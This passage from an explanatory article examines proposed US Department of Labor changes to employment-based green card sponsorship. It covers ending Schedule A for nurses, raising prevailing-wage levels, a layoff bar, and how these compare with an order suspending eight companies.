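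A two-year bar would end most arguments over letters, since sending one would no longer be enough. Employers and the department would argue about which jobs belong to the same occupation, where an area's boundaries lie and whether someone who left had been laid off. Those disputes would be more bitter because the employer could lose the whole application rather than the cost of a mailing.

### Nurses and Schedule A

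Schedule A is the list that exempts nurses, physical therapists and certain people of exceptional ability from the labor market test. The department estimates that the immigration service receives an average of 23,835 Schedule A petitions a year.

The department now wants to abolish the list. Rahman quoted the department as explaining that it "no longer possesses evidence that there is a nationwide shortage" of US nurses and physical therapists. Nurses could still get green cards through a job, but the hospital sponsoring each nurse would first have to advertise the position and obtain a certification.

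In December 2023, under President Biden, the department asked employers whether it should add occupations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to the list, according to Justia's *Employment and Training Administration December 21, 2023* (2023). If it had added software developers, most of the companies now under suspension could have sponsored many of their engineers without a labor market test.

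Other federal figures seem to contradict the department on nurses. The Health Resources and Services Administration projects that the country will be 8 percent short of registered nurses in 2028. The projected shortage is 24 percent outside metropolitan areas and 5 percent within them, Rahman reported.

Both the department and its critics can use those numbers. A shortage almost five times as severe in rural areas is a poor reason to exempt every hospital in Boston or Los Angeles, and a local labor market test should let a rural hospital prove its need. But the hospital would have to pay for that test. Michelle Canero, an immigration lawyer and board member of the advocacy group Immigrants' List, told Rahman that small rural hospitals often lacked the resources to comply and were least able to leave shifts empty.

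Canero also said the change would add more than a year before a hospital could file a nurse's green card petition. That is plausible, since a 315-day review would follow the recruitment. But the nurse's total wait might grow by much less. Hospitals generally sponsor nurses in the EB-3 category, where even people from countries without a special backlog faced a wait of more than two years in November 2026. The nurse's place in that queue would date from the day the hospital applied to the department, so the review would overlap with that wait. The main added delay would be the months the hospital spent recruiting before it applied. If the queue later disappeared, the review would delay the nurse's arrival too.

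Ending Schedule A would not reduce the number of green cards either. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to RFI Related to Schedule A Occupations* (2024) defended the list by explaining that it speeds up the process without adding visas. Abolishing it would mostly make sponsorship slower, more expensive and less certain for hospitals. The association told Rahman that losing the list would worsen shortages of nurses and physical therapists.

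The American Nurses Association also wants to keep nurses on the list, even though its members could gain from less foreign competition. Its president, Jennifer Mensik Kennedy, said that recruitment alone couldn't solve the problem and that the country also had to improve staffing and working conditions. Training capacity also limits the supply of nurses. US nursing schools turned away 93,176 qualified applications in 2025, although one person may have submitted several.

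If the change led employers to file a PERM application for every Schedule A petition they now send to the immigration service, the department's caseload would grow by 22 percent, to about 132,600 applications a year. The increase would affect every employer in the line, including those that don't hire nurses. At that volume, each $1,000 increase in the cost of an application would cost employers a total of about $133 million a year.

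Ending the list would also remove a narrow way around the October order. Microsoft can still use the list to sponsor a scientist of exceptional ability because the immigration service handles Schedule A cases, though that scientist might also qualify for another category that skips PERM.

### The proposal to raise wages

A separate proposal would raise the pay that employers must offer. The Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment of Certain Foreign Nationals* (2026), published on March 27, covers both PERM and the H-1B. It would keep the four wage levels that the department uses for jobs of increasing skill and move each one up the local pay scale for the occupation. EY's *DOL proposes rule to change computation of prevailing wages* gives the figures:

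| Wage level | Current percentile | Proposed percentile |
|---|---|---|
| I (entry) | 17th | 34th |
| II | 34th | 52nd |
| III | 50th | 70th |
| IV (most skilled) | 67th | 88th |

Employers must now pay a sponsored level II engineer a higher salary than about a third of local engineers earn. Under the proposed rule, that salary would have to be higher than what half of them earn. Barnes & Thornburg estimated the average increase at about $14,000 a year per sponsored worker.

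The Department of Labor argued that the proposed rule would bring foreign workers' wages closer to those of Americans with similar skills and reduce the incentive to underpay them. The rule would also make the labor market test harder to pass, because a better-paid job should attract more applications from qualified Americans.

Whether the new levels are fair depends on how well they match real skill. More than half of the engineers in a city may earn less than an employer would have to pay a level II worker, and some of them will have more experience than that worker. An employer might then have to pay a foreigner more than an equally qualified American, which goes beyond preventing underpayment. Economists disagree about whether H-1B workers earn less than similar Americans on average, so the evidence for a large increase in required wages at every employer is weak. The case is stronger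 at companies such as Wipro, where Borjas found a large pay gap.

Employers could still base the wage on a private survey instead of the new percentiles, an option Ogletree Deakins described as flexibility for specialized labor markets. Large companies that already buy detailed pay data could do this more easily than small businesses.

The comment period for the wage proposal closed on May 26, 2026. The department could then finalize, change or withdraw the proposal, but it is unclear whether it had decided by early December. The department last tried to make similar changes in 2020, through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The courts set that rule aside, as The National Law Review noted. This time the department asked for comments first, so challengers would have to attack the substance of the rule.

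### A rule for everyone or an order against eight

The October order applies to companies whose yearly certifications have averaged only about 6 percent of the number of applications the department receives. The proposed rule would cover all the rest, including Amazon, Google, hospitals, restaurants and meatpackers. Because it would treat competitors alike, Microsoft's engineers, who can now move to Google for sponsorship, couldn't avoid a longer labor market test by changing employers.

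Sonderling announced the order at a press conference without publishing any findings about the companies. Before it can adopt the rule, however, the department has to publish the proposed text and its reasons, wait for comments and respond to the important ones. If it abolishes Schedule A, it will have to address the shortage projections, and a court can set the rule aside if the department's response is unreasonable.

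This slower process makes a rule harder to undo. A future labor secretary could lift the suspensions in a day. To restore Schedule A or shorten the layoff bar, the secretary would normally have to propose another rule and take comments. Employers have used the present recruitment system since 2005, under four presidents. The 2023 plan to extend Schedule A, by contrast, never got beyond a request for information, and the next administration could drop it.

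IANS reported that the department has proposed a 90-day transition to the new rule for employers that are already preparing applications. Google and Amazon can file under the current rules before and during that period. If the suspension lasts until the new rule takes effect, Microsoft and the seven other suspended companies will miss that chance and have to sponsor their remaining workers under the stricter test.
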